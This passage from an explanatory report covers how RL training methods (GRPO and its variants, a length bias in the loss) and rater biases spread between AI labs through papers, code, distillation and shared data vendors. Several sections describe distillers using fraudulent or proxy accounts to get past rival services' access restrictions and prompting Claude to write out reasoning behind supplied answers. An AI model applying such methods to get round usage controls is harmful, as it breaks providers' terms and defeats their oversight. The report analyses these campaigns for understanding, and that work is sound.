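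*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and R1's success. That seems right, though R1's success mostly showed the value of verifiable rewards rather than of GRPO itself. Two early replications, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, used verifiable rewards with PPO instead of GRPO and saw the same growth in answer length that DeepSeek had reported.

### What the variants changed

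Several teams found that GRPO's clipping kept training from reinforcing rare but useful words. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping stops the increase, while a token at 90% has no effective limit. DAPO raises the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. In *MiniMax-M1* (2025), MiniMax reports that words such as "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders, were clipped after the first of 16 updates on each batch and then contributed nothing. CISPO instead caps the weight on each token's contribution, so no token drops out. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert describes this as accepting some bias in exchange for less noise.

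DeepSeek had evidently run into the same problem. In its revised report on R1, it says it set ε to 10 in the first round of reinforcement learning, which hardly limits increases, and warns that a lower value cuts off the learning signal from many tokens. This may be one of the details the DAPO researchers were missing.

DAPO made three other changes. It discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, penalises answers that approach the maximum length, and averages the loss over all the tokens in a group rather than within each answer first. Adding the changes one at a time raised the AIME 2024 score from 30% to 50%. Discarding the uniform groups came last and brought the largest gain, from 42% to 50%, although the gain from each change might have been different in another order.

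GSPO addresses a problem with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, or "experts". *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that about 10% of the experts a Qwen3 model used for the same answer changed after each update. These changes made GRPO's token ratios fluctuate sharply, which could make training collapse. GSPO instead computes one ratio for the whole answer and keeps or clips the answer as a unit. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on a Qwen3 model of the same size in which removing the ratio's weighting but keeping the clipping gave almost the same learning curves, so most of the benefit seems to come from the clipping.

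| Method | Developer and date | Main change | How it averages over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | DeepSeek, February 2024 | Replaces PPO's value model with the group average | Within each answer, then across answers |
| Dr. GRPO | Sea AI Lab and two Singapore universities, March 2025 | Removes the divisions by answer length and standard deviation | Divides by a fixed constant |
| DAPO | ByteDance and Tsinghua, March 2025 | Raises the upper clip and discards uniform groups | Across all tokens in the group |
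| CISPO | MiniMax, June 2025 | Caps token weights instead of dropping tokens | Across all tokens in the group |
| GSPO | Alibaba's Qwen team, July 2025 | Uses one ratio and one clip per answer | Within each answer, then across answers |

Other researchers now reuse these variants. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses DAPO's formula, *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO at every stage of training, and *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) uses CISPO's update as a baseline. But the variants' changes to GRPO aren't always necessary. Jayadas and colleagues cite the JustRL project, in which nearly plain GRPO with one fixed set of settings matched or beat more elaborate pipelines on two small models.

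### A length bias in the formula

The last column of the table matters for the question of shared biases. Because GRPO first averages within each answer, it divides the advantage by the number of tokens. Suppose two of the six wrong answers from the earlier example are 200 and 2,000 tokens long. Both have an advantage of −0.58, but each token's share is −0.0029 in the short answer and −0.00029 in the long one. Longer wrong answers therefore get a smaller penalty per token, while correct answers get a larger boost per token when they are short.

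Liu and colleagues identified the flaw in March 2025 and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") to fix it. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with both versions. Answers grew longer at first under both, so some of the growth came with real improvement. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the gains had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, without reducing accuracy. *RL in Name Only* (2025) supports the explanation with a simpler training method, which produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. But the flaw does not explain everything about GRPO. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right answers with training on wrong ones, and its findings about performance held under the corrected formula.

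Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. For example, it triples the advantages when one of eight answers is correct, but only doubles them when four are correct.

The length flaw is older than GRPO. PPO's objective does not divide by answer length, but Liu and colleagues found the division in the PPO code of all five open projects they examined, including the widely used libraries TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. MiniMax and the Qwen team repeat the mistake in their 2025 papers, which both print PPO's objective with the division.

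So a lab could pick up this bias from a paper or by installing a library, without sharing data or raters with another lab. It could also keep the flaw while adopting later improvements. *AgentMath* (2025) adopts DAPO's higher clip limit and omits the KL penalty, but its formula still divides by answer length. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also divides by answer length, though it came out over a year after the fix. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, presents Dr. GRPO as a standard repair.

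It is unclear whether R1's own training had the flaw. The original GRPO formula includes the division, but the formula in DeepSeek's revised R1 report does not. The revised formula treats each answer as a unit, yet a remark in the same report about clipping tokens suggests that the code worked token by token. The PPO code also shows that a published formula may not match what a lab ran.

The same flaw can also change answer length in opposite directions. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan trained the same Qwen model with GRPO and with GSPO, keeping everything else the same. Both formulas divide by answer length, but the model's answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. The researchers think this is because GSPO's clipping removes more wrong answers than right ones, so the preference for short correct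 answers has more effect. They consider the flaw minor in GRPO, where right and wrong answers roughly balance. The direction also depended on the training problems, as GSPO shortened answers when the model trained on one dataset but lengthened them when the team added DAPO's harder maths problems.

These experiments mostly measured reasoning on math and science problems, so they don't show whether the flaw makes a chatbot's ordinary replies longer. Replies can also grow for reasons unrelated to the formula. CISPO does not divide by the length of each answer, but MiniMax still had trouble with length on tasks without an automatic check, because its reward model scored long answers higher than better short ones. Balancing the reward model's training data beforehand often failed to prevent this, so MiniMax monitored answer length throughout training and recalibrated the reward model whenever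 answers grew longer without getting better.

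## How do training methods pass between competing labs?

GRPO's length bias could reach a lab through a published formula or shared code. Labs also use one another's released models and datasets, hire one another's researchers, buy from the same suppliers, and train on the answers of rivals' models. Another model's answers may reflect many of the original raters' judgments about what makes a good answer, whereas a published algorithm contains none of them.

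### Papers and technical reports

The recent case with the clearest dates is MOPD, a method for merging specialist models that Xiaomi published in January 2026. DeepSeek reported using it after three months, NVIDIA after five, and Beam's developers after ten. These are gaps between publication dates, so they only roughly indicate how long adoption took. DeepSeek must have chosen its method some time before its April report, and may have been working on something similar before Xiaomi published.

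DeepSeek certainly had most of the components. DeepSeek-V3.2 had already merged specialists, though by fine-tuning on their text, and Alibaba had used on-policy distillation to train small Qwen3 models from a large one. Hugging Face cites Alibaba's estimate that this took about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning. So the only step DeepSeek could have taken from Xiaomi was combining the two techniques. GLM-5's developers reported a related method in February, a month after Xiaomi. That is hardly enough time to read a report, rebuild a pipeline and train a large model, so they probably developed their method independently. On the Interconnects podcast, Lambert credits Xiaomi with being first but describes the change as "a march over time".

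Shared mistakes are often better evidence of copying than shared successes. Two teams may well find the same good idea independently, but they are less likely to both add the same needless step, such as dividing by answer length. If they do, they may have taken it from a common source rather than from each other.

Rivals don't always adopt a published method quickly. GRPO was public for eleven months before R1 made it widely known. After R1, Ai2 took another ten months to release its own reasoning model, Olmo 3. Timbers thought this was a decent pace, though he would have preferred six months. Lambert thought it was slow, because Ai2 had fitted reasoning into its existing recipe instead of rebuilding R1's, which he considers the harder task with the higher ceiling. He adds that Olmo 3 pushed the limits of what Ai2 could organise. A lab's size and structure can therefore delay its adoption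 of a published method.

### Code, weights and datasets

Open training code, such as the DAPO code released in March 2025, saves a lab from working out the details that papers omit. By July 2026 Hugging Face was teaching on-policy distillation in a public course using its own library, TRL. Code can carry flaws such as the length bias, but it contains preferences about answers only if someone has written them into a reward function.

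When a lab releases a model's weights, anyone can use the model to generate training data. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released smaller models, which it had made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on reasoning generated by R1. DeepSeek's terms explicitly allow others to train models on R1's outputs. A lab that fine-tunes on R1's reasoning also copies DeepSeek's choice to have that reasoning written in the first person, even if the lab would have chosen differently.

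Datasets can pass on the same habits even if the lab never runs the original model. The OpenThoughts project released its third set of reasoning examples in June 2025, and Ai2 used OpenThoughts data in Olmo 3 five months later. Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples came largely from Qwen and DeepSeek models, so this is also a documented case of an American lab learning from Chinese ones.

### Employees and suppliers

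Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that reports leave out. Lambert says that companies and non-profits ask him for advice on post-training, but that he can't give much without spending twenty hours a week on the details of their recipe. He thinks even a fully documented recipe is hard for outsiders to modify. If so, a lab gains more by hiring someone who built a recipe than by reading about it. Lambert and Timbers both left Ai2 in 2026, but their departures raise few questions about secrets because Ai2 publishes its recipes.

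The best-known dispute over trade secrets is between two American labs. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that employees who left for OpenAI had taken confidential information, including source code. According to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), US District Judge Rita Lin dismissed an early version of the suit in February 2026. On June 15 she dismissed the amended version with prejudice, so xAI cannot refile it and could revive it only on appeal.

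The amended complaint centred on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI. Lin found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to disclose secrets about the chatbot Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have disclosed any. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports more broadly that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its information. The court ruled on the complaint without a trial, so its decision provides no evidence that xAI's methods reached OpenAI, but doesn't rule it out.

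Staff who move to another lab could also bring the wording of rater instructions, or a view of how raters should judge answers. This would spread a bias that appears in no paper, but the reported claims in xAI's suit concerned source code and other confidential information, not raters.

Methods could also pass between labs through data suppliers, because a company that sells human data to several labs sees what each one asks for. OpenAI, for example, bought human data from Scale AI for InstructGPT in 2022. Such purchases give vendors the opportunity to pass methods on, but don't show that they did. Vendors can also spread a bias without leaking a lab's methods, by giving the same raters to two customers.

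### What a rival's answers reveal

Distillation from a competitor means training on the outputs of another developer's model. According to Hugging Face, a student model can learn from a teacher either by matching the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, which requires access to the teacher's inner workings, or by imitating the teacher's finished text. A company that pays for Claude or ChatGPT gets mainly text, so it can't use a closed rival's model as a teacher in MOPD, which needs the teacher's probability for every token the student writes.

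A student that trains on a teacher's text still learns the answers, their format and tone, and any reasoning the teacher displays. It may also learn the teacher's name. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude because they trained on text in which that introduction regularly appeared.

The reasoning is harder to get. Lambert says that distillers have to get around the intended behaviour of a rival's service to extract the reasoning, and that the answers would be very hard to train on without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning behind them. This produces a plausible explanation that a student model can learn from, though it may not be the reasoning that led to the answer.

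A student cannot copy the teacher's reward model or its raters' instructions. In DPO, for instance, the implied difference in reward between two answers is β times the change in their log odds during training, so calculating it requires the starting model. Suppose a teacher gives the rocket explanation of the moon landing nine times as often as the Apollo one, and β was 0.5. If the starting model gave the two equally often, the rocket answer's reward was about 1.1 points higher (0.5 × ln 9). If the starting model already favored the rocket answer nine to one, the rewards were equal.

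A rival lab sees the same text in both cases. Without the starting model, it cannot tell how much of the preference came from the raters and how much from earlier training. If a developer releases the weights of both the starting model and the finished one, anyone can make a rough estimate. But the student model learns the nine-to-one preference either way, so it can inherit a bias without anyone at its lab knowing where it came from.

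A rival can also ask the teacher to grade answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek gave Claude rubric-based grading tasks, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Claude's judgments would then determine which of the student's answers were reinforced, though this would not reveal the reward model Anthropic used. If Claude preferred long or confident answers, that preference would directly affect the student's training, even if the student never imitated Claude's writing.

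### Accusations and replies in 2026

Some of this distillation is undisputed because the researchers involved described it themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which AsiaOne published. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 of the model's answers and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

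The disputed claims are about scale and secrecy. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. By comparison, the fastest lab took three months to report using MOPD.

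Anthropic reported larger numbers in September. *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, puts them at over 23 million exchanges for Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of September, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

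The US government made the same case. In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest generally available model (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). In a joint advisory on September 8, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency dated the practice to at least late 2024 and named companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying that distillation forms the core of these companies' AI strategy.

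China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson instead defended distillation as a neutral, common technique and accused Washington of double standards, because some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Ai2 disclosed doing so for Olmo 3, but it used openly released models, whereas Anthropic's complaint is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of use. A US official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

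Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, responded to the claim that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 by joking that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 came out on July 1 and Kimi K3 on July 15. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quotes him along with outside experts who objected that officials had given no evidence and that a model's output is not copyrighted. Anthropic actually launched Fable 5 on June 9, but that still leaves only five weeks between the releases. The short gap weakens the claim about Fable 5, but not Anthropic's February allegation that Moonshot had distilled earlier Claude models.

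Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. Anthropic attributes the distillation campaigns to specific labs using account records, network addresses and tips from other companies, none of which outsiders can check. Its numbers may be right, but it has an interest in the accusations because it sells the models it says were distilled and supports export controls that the accusations help to justify.

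### How much distillation contributes

The US official who spoke to Reuters said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert also thinks that distillation matters less than policymakers in Washington believe. He says it is most useful for SFT, especially when a lab enters a new domain, such as research-level physics, where its own models can't yet write good examples. SFT datasets of this kind contain on the order of a million prompts. The lab then still has to generate and filter more data and run long reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. He therefore expects distillation to keep getting less important. He also thinks Fable 5 came too late for its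 outputs to have been used to train Kimi K3.

Lambert doubts that Chinese labs use the strongest American models during reinforcement learning, because it would cost too much and gain them little. He thinks DeepSeek made few grading requests, probably for a small experiment. That fits the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic counted in February better than the 12.1 million it reported in September, although the September total doesn't show how many exchanges involved grading.

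The raw counts are also hard to compare with dataset sizes, because a coding agent may call a model dozens of times to finish one task. If each task took 50 calls, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would cover 460,000 tasks, which is a large training set but not far beyond the usual size.

Lambert's experience with open models suggests another reason for doubt. He says the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo had great trouble switching to the strongest teacher models, and that the best teacher was often a smaller, unexpected model. If so, access to the best American model is less useful than it seems, and a lab's models may pick up habits from whichever teacher suits its training recipe.

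### Which habits come with the answers

Distillation could strongly affect a model's style even if it adds little to performance. It supplies examples early in post-training, and later reinforcement learning on mathematics or code is unlikely to remove a turn of phrase that doesn't affect the result. For example, some other labs' models call themselves Claude, which their developers presumably didn't want.

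The choice of prompts limits what a student model can learn from another lab's model. Anthropic says the campaigns it described in February mainly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning. These prompts would produce many examples of how Claude writes a program, but fewer of how it responds to a user who is wrong about history or wants praise for a bad poem. Such distillation seems more likely to spread Claude's formatting and reasoning style than its degree of sycophancy. A lab that collected ordinary conversations instead would get more of both.

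Anthropic's September report also describes a practice that can make two models appear to share a bias even if neither was trained on the other's answers. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, summarises the report's claim that Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests in ten days, mostly to Claude Opus, and showed users the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot allegedly kept some of these exchanges for training, and declined Bloomberg's request for comment. If the claim is true, a researcher who compared Claude with Kimi's online service might find the same errors in both because Claude had produced both sets of answers. Running Kimi's downloadable weights directly would avoid this problem.

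## Which companies supply human data to several labs, and what do the labs then share?

Human-data vendors recruit raters and experts and sell their work to AI developers. The largest vendors sell to competing labs, so two labs that never train on each other's answers can still learn from the same people. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the human-data market.

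### The market at the end of 2026

Scale AI supplied some of InstructGPT's raters, and in 2025 Nieman Lab listed OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among its customers. Its Outlier platform, launched in 2023, pays remote workers by the hour to write test prompts and grade answers for accuracy and grammar. Surge AI has more than a million workers and contracts with most of the highest-valued labs, according to Contrary Research, which writes for investors. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a report on the Chinese data trade, cites a Forbes figure of about $1.2 billion for Surge's 2024 revenue.

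Three founders started Mercor in 2023 to match engineers abroad with technology companies. They moved into training data when AI developers kept asking them for professionals. According to financial documents The Information saw in 2026, Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of that year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Mercor told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two newer labs, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

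Gross revenue counts everything customers pay, including the large share that Mercor passes on to its raters, so the $614 million is a better guide to how much work labs bought than to what Mercor kept after paying them. In *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*, Zeff reports a claim that Surge and Scale count revenue the same way.

Handshake AI and Turing also grew out of recruitment. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* describes Handshake AI as an offshoot of a job network for students and graduates, and Turing as a supplier of technical staff that now sells training data. Handshake's best-documented customer is OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026) describes a joint project called Stagecraft, in which 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers write realistic tasks from occupations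 such as soil science and commercial flying.

Vendors rarely publish their customer lists, so most of what outsiders know comes from the press. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* identifies Meta as a Mercor customer. King's *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Turing and a newer vendor, AfterQuery, have sold data to Chinese labs, but it doesn't name the labs.

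| Vendor | Labs reported as customers | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral | Press profile of its founder, 2025 |
| Mercor | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab | The Information, July 2026 |
| Mercor | Meta, which paused its contracts in 2026 | Business Insider, November 2025 |
| Scale AI | OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft | Nieman Lab, 2025 |
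| Scale AI | Google, which planned to leave | Reuters, June 2025, cited by Buteau |
| Handshake AI | OpenAI | Shopifreaks, April 2026 |
| Turing and AfterQuery | Chinese labs, not named | King, August 2026 |

Anthropic and Google have each bought from both Surge and Mercor, and OpenAI has bought from at least three of these vendors. But a lab counts as a customer whether it spends $300,000 or $300 million, and the reports seldom describe what it bought. The type of data matters because a set of coding tasks, for example, is unlikely to teach a model to flatter people.

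The kind of human data that labs buy has also changed. ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature about the raters, explains that chatbots trained on people's ratings learned to sound clever but weren't reliable enough for professional work. Labs responded by paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. Labs therefore spend much of the money in this market on something other than the simple comparisons used to train InstructGPT.

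### Meta's stake in Scale

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, and several other key staff. Scale had been selling to Meta's rivals, and its work for them could reveal a lot about their plans. A lab that orders 10,000 hard tax questions probably has a model that is bad at tax. The instructions it sends with the order also describe how it wants the model to answer.

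Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Buteau concludes that neutrality has become part of what a vendor sells. *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also warns that vendors might give competitors access to valuable data and intellectual property. The departures show how seriously customers took this risk, but they are not evidence that Scale passed anything to Meta.

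Mercor seems to have gained from the deal. Its annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to over $450 million by September, which SiliconANGLE (2025) attributes partly to customers who had reportedly stopped working with Scale. Some labs that left Scale to protect their secrets therefore probably ended up sharing Mercor as a supplier.

They may have kept some of the same raters. According to *Feeding the machine*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had earlier recruited engineers for Scale, which had asked for a thousand coders. When the engineers complained about missing pay, he decided to bypass Scale. Scale later sued Mercor, alleging that a former Scale employee who moved there had stolen more than 100 confidential documents about its customer strategies and other matters.

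### The breach at Mercor

In late March 2026, attackers reportedly reached Mercor's data through LiteLLM, an open-source package that connects software to AI models. The breach may have exposed up to four terabytes of internal data, including raters' personal information. Several class-action lawsuits followed, and Meta paused its work with Mercor, as Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) also reports.

The breach shows that sharing a vendor is risky even when the vendor is honest. Mercor worked for several competing labs, so one attack could expose material from all of them. A rival could learn from leaked instructions what a lab wants its raters to reward, and could train directly on leaked ratings. There is no public evidence that any lab has done either with material from this breach.

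Mercor kept growing after the breach. By August it was reportedly discussing new funding at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of October 2025.

### Sales to Chinese labs

On August 5, 2026, Anna Tong reported in Forbes that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors. *The $500M Side Door*, a Roko's Basilisk newsletter, recounts her article. Sales teams from the big American vendors went to a machine-learning conference in Seoul and found Chinese labs waiting with lists of what they wanted. Tencent's list covered finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, had travelled to China to meet lab executives. Surge and AfterQuery told Forbes that they don't disclose customers, and Mercor declined to comment.

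The total is a rough estimate that two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave Forbes, based on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that the total covers data services in general, with no separate figure for training environments, the simulated tasks that labs use for reinforcement learning.

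Forbes's figures for individual vendors account for only a small part of the total. Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs. If that quarter accounted for half of the $614 million, the Chinese share was about $6 million, or $25 million a year. AfterQuery gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers. That leaves more than $400 million for Surge, Turing and the other vendors. Huxiu's report on the data trade estimates that China's core budget for advanced training data is at most 2 billion yuan, or under $300 million. Unless the two estimates cover different things, at least one is wrong.

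The argument resumed in December, when the founders of Scale and another vendor, Micro1, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers, according to a Forbes article summarised in Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Foody confirmed that Mercor has such customers but said they bring in less than 1% of revenue, and he denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. His critics compete with Mercor, although Scale did walk away from a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is looking for more customers among Chinese developers, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

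These sales are legal. Dagher explains that the US Justice Department restricts sales of Americans' personal data to China, but that the rule excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, and much of what AI vendors sell is data of this kind. He wants the government to extend the rule to training data.

This trade seems to connect the two countries' models only to a limited extent. *Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025) found that the two countries largely rely on separate data industries. Alibaba and ByteDance run their own platforms for recruiting professionals, Siriser and Xpert, which typically pay 100 to 500 yuan per task and keep broad rights to reuse the work, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). The blogger tomwong001 writes in *The data industry is still immature* that Chinese labs usually prefer to build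 data themselves because what they can buy is relatively poor. Even if correct, the Forbes estimate of $500 million across six labs is modest compared with the more than $1 billion that Anthropic alone discussed spending on training environments in a year.

### What two customers of one vendor share

Two labs can use the same vendor without using the same raters. If a vendor had a million people and randomly assigned 1,000 to each of two customers, on average one person would work for both. If it had 30,000 people and assigned 3,000 to each customer, on average 300 would work for both, or a tenth of each group. Real assignments aren't random, and the overlap is probably higher in specialised fields. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes demand for former employees of particular companies who know how those companies work. Few people fit such a description,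 so two labs looking for the same expertise may well get the same people.

Labs that use different vendors may still share raters. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $930 per person per week, or 21 hours' work at $45 an hour. Many of them therefore have time to work for a second vendor, though nobody has published how many do.

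The ifeng feature describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who answered an advertisement from Crossing Hurdles and was sent to Mercor. On her first project there, several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, then ideal answers, then long lists of criteria for an ideal answer. Managers referred only to "the client". The project stopped after two days, and Mercor soon offered her another, in which she judged real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions. Katya could have worked for two competing labs within a few weeks without knowing it.

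Screening can make raters alike before they judge anything. If every applicant faces the same AI interviewer, people who do badly with it are excluded from every customer's pool. But a lab can also choose its own raters. For InstructGPT, OpenAI selected people partly by how closely their rankings of sample answers agreed with its researchers' rankings. Two labs using this method on the same applicants would select different people if their researchers ranked the answers differently.

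The customer's instructions probably matter more than the choice of vendor. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first when they compared answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same rater could prefer a confident answer with a small error under one instruction and reject it under the other. In OpenAI's Stagecraft project, freelancers invent a persona with a job, define its goals and the finished work it needs, and write prompts to match. Handshake, the vendor, reviews each submission twice, and OpenAI reviews it a third time. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026) describes project documents that direct contractors to make the tasks reflect real work. OpenAI has a lot of control over this data, and another Handshake customer with different instructions could get quite different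 data.

Reviews also push raters towards the reviewers' standards, since a rater who keeps disagreeing risks losing the work. Pressure for speed could have a similar effect. According to a summary of Business Insider's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding*, Handshake suspended the accounts of five contractors on OpenAI projects in the winter of 2025–26, giving reasons that included taking longer than its time benchmarks. A rater who has to hurry has good reason to judge an answer by what is quick to see, such as its length, its headings and how confident it sounds. Insecure work adds to the pressure. Katya had lost her first project without warning, so she accepted the second on a Sunday evening, with training due to start 45 minutes later, and worked until she had to sleep. These pressures could plausibly lead different vendors to produce the same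 bias, but none of these reports includes measurements of the raters' judgments.

### Selling the same thing twice

Labs share most when a vendor sells two of them the same data. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, asked 18 people at labs and start-ups about the market for training environments. Vendors sell environments and tasks either exclusively to one customer or to several. Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much, so a vendor would need four or five non-exclusive sales to earn as much as it does from one exclusive deal. The premium suggests that vendors expect to sell popular packages several times, and that some labs will pay a lot to prevent it.

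Roko's Basilisk describes a similar trade in ready-made datasets in two ways. In one passage, vendors develop their methods on custom projects for OpenAI or Anthropic, then use them to make a standard package for several buyers. In another, they build a dataset for one lab and resell it. Customers get separate samples of similar judgments if a vendor reuses its methods and staff, but identical judgments, including every odd choice by an individual rater, if it resells the data. Experiments by Bommasani and colleagues suggest that this difference matters less as datasets grow.

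A training environment contains judgments in a different form. It might be a working copy of a spreadsheet program, with hundreds of tasks and a grader that scores each attempt. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says labs outsource much of the work of building environments because copying existing websites takes a lot of routine programming. Barber and Denain report prices of around $20,000 for a simple copy of a website and around $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack. Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing all sell environments as well as ratings.

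Experts decide what counts as success, even when a program does the grading. Dagher writes that for one recent test suite, Mercor had 256 professionals, with an average of nearly 13 years' experience, spend five to ten days each building simulated firms. If two labs bought the same environments, their models would practise the same tasks and earn rewards by the same standards. Taste matters little in grading a spreadsheet sum, but the grading of a client memo may well reflect how consultants and bankers like to write.

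Even so, two labs can use the same environment differently. Most buyers want environments for reinforcement learning, but some also collect successful attempts and use them for SFT. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing labs prefer this because it is simpler. The vendor often doesn't know which method its customer uses.

### Raters who use AI

Raters at unrelated vendors could also agree because they consult the same chatbot. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Contractors Hired To Humanise ChatGPT Were Caught Using AI* (2026) reports that a 404 Media investigation found contractors reviewing outputs for OpenAI had used AI tools despite explicit bans. Some lost their jobs, and others were removed from the project. One researcher at a young lab asked Barber and Denain how anyone could make sure that contractors are "not just using LLMs".

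The incentives can be stronger further down the supply chain. Huxiu's report on the data trade describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that passed through layers of subcontractors until the pay was 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Only the first 5% of the data was carefully labelled, and the rest was padding. The report also describes experts who lend their names to data they didn't make.

Even if only a minority of raters copy a chatbot's choices, they could give two labs the same bias. Suppose raters at two vendors, judging on their own, choose the longer of two equally good answers half the time, while a popular chatbot chooses it 70% of the time. If a fifth of the raters at each vendor copy the chatbot, both vendors' data will favour the longer answer 54% of the time. The two labs that buy this data will then have the same length bias, although they share no vendor, rater or instruction,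 and changing vendors would not remove it.

Nobody knows how common this is. Public cases involve people who were caught, and careful use of AI is hard to detect. Some use is open and deliberate. Dagher writes that vendors use leading models to generate data and to judge other models' attempts, and that Mercor now spends more on tokens from AI models than on its employees. Human feedback and feedback from AI judges are therefore less distinct than dataset labels suggest.

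### Why the overlap may be small

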